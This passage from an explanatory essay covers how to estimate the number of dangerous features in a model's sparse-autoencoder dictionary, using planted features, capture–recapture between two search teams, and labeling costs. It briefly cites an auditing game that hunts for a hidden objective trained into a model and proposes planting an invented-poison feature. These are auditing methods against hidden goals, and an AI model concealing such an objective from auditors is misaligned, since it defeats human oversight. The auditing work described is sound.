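Suppose a search finds 200 dangerous features and 16 of 20 test features. Its estimated recall is 80%, so the estimated total is 250 and about 50 remain. The 95% interval for recall is 56% to 94%, which puts the total between about 210 and 355. This is far tighter than the bound of 2,970 from the random sample, but it is valid only if the search is as good at finding genuine dangerous features as test ones. If the true recall were 20%, as it was for Blair and Maron's lawyers, the total would be 1,000.

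Establishing a high recall requires many test features. If a search finds all 59 of 59 test features, we can be 95% confident that its recall is at least 95%.

Software engineers have used this idea since the early 1970s, when Harlan Mills of IBM proposed planting errors in a program to see how many of them testers would find. Planted errors tend to be easier to find than real ones, which makes the testing look more thorough than it is. Known dangerous features create a similar bias because someone has already found them, often with the same methods being tested.

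Planting a feature in a finished dictionary is harder than planting an error in a program. A team could hide the labels of known features and return those features to the unlabeled pile, but the searchers may recognize them. The team could instead train a copy of the model on documents about an invented poison, train a new dictionary on that copy, and see whether searchers who don't know about the poison find its feature. This also tests whether the dictionary has such a feature at all. Marks mentions a related experiment, an auditing game in which investigators looked for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. In that game, searching text by meaning was a strong alternative to the autoencoder, so a recall test should include simple methods too. Estimating recall would take far more than one planted objective.

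### Two searches and their overlap

If no suitable test features exist, two teams can test each other by searching the same dictionary separately. Suppose one team finds 30 dangerous features, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. Since the second team found 60% of the first team's features, the capture–recapture calculation used for the fish pond puts the total at

30 × 24/18 = 40

Together the teams found 36 different features, so about four remain. The teams can match their finds exactly because the entries all belong to one dictionary. Features from separate training runs match only approximately.

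The standard error of about 3 assumes that a feature one team missed was no harder for the other team to find. Suppose the dictionary has 40 dangerous features that are easy to find and 60 that neither team's method can detect. The expected counts are still 30, 24 and 18, and the estimate is still 40, although the total is 100. If each team had a 5% chance of finding each hard feature, the expected counts would give an estimate of about 49.

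The formula can also overestimate the total. If one team concentrates on weapons and the other on deception, the lists might share only six features, and the formula would give 120.

Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) ran a million test cases on each of 27 versions of one program, written by different programmers who had no contact with each other. Most versions were very reliable, but several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. If two feature searches both start from prompts written by the same language model, their misses would probably overlap much more than these failures did.

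A better pair of teams would use different evidence. One team could look for features that fire on contrasting texts, and the other could look for features that change the model's output in a dangerous direction when amplified. Even then, both might miss very rare features, so the estimate is probably a minimum. Researchers can check it against a random audit, whose coverage does not depend on how hard a feature is to search for.

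### Is labeling everything now affordable?

The open pipeline of Paulo and colleagues cost about $200 per million labels in 2024, so price was already a small obstacle. A much stronger labeler costs more but is still affordable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists its most capable public model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a short reading with 2,000 input tokens, enough for 40 brief passages and instructions, and 200 output tokens would cost 2.4 cents. A long reading with ten times as many tokens, to include hard negatives and some reasoning, would cost 24 cents.

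The last row of the table uses the pace of the three experts in the study by Kim and colleagues, who judged about 75 features an hour.

| Reader | One feature | All 12 million live features | A check of 350,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model, 2024 | $0.0002 | $2,400 | $70 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, short reading | $0.024 | $288,000 | $8,400 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, long reading | $0.24 | $2.9 million | $84,000 |
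| Human expert | 48 seconds | 160,000 hours | 4,700 hours |

A large laboratory could afford a strong machine label for every live feature. Carefully checking 350,000 features by hand would take one person two to three years of full-time work. Having experts read the whole dictionary would be impractical because it would take 160,000 hours, or about 90 years of full-time work.

These figures leave out the cost of collecting passages. A feature that fires on one token in a billion needs about 40 billion tokens of text to supply 40 passages. One run over that text can collect passages for all the features, but it could easily cost more than the labels.

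Some public dictionaries already have a machine label for every entry, but that does not mean every entry has been reliably read. Kim and colleagues studied one such dictionary and estimated that only about half of its labels were adequate. Smith and colleagues had a similar impression of Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their labels. They write that when one types in an arbitrary sentence, the features that become active do not seem to match crisp explanations perfectly.

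Labeling every entry by machine removes the sampling error but not the labeling error. If careful readers confirm 2,100 of the features the machine flags, and its sensitivity is between 46% and 88%, as in the earlier test on 20 known features, the dictionary could contain about 2,400 to 4,600 dangerous features. More labels from the same machine would not narrow this range, but a larger sensitivity test or a check of the features it did not flag could.

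The labeler's safeguards may cause some of the misses. Fable 5.2 has strong protections against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, and these might block a request to describe passages about culturing a pathogen. The missing labels would then be concentrated among the dangerous features the team is looking for. The team could avoid these misses by treating every feature the labeler refuses to describe as possibly dangerous and reading it carefully.

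For the invented dictionary, a reasonable plan would be to label everything by machine, then have people read the 122,000 or so suspects and check 350,000 randomly chosen features from the rest. At the experts' pace, this would take about 6,300 hours. The people doing the check should not see the machine's labels, because a plausible but wrong label could lead them to the same mistake. If they find no dangerous features among the 350,000, the upper bound on the number remaining is 100 if readers recognize every dangerous feature they see, and about 143 if they recognize 70%. No bound would cover a kind of danger that neither the machine nor the readers can recognize.
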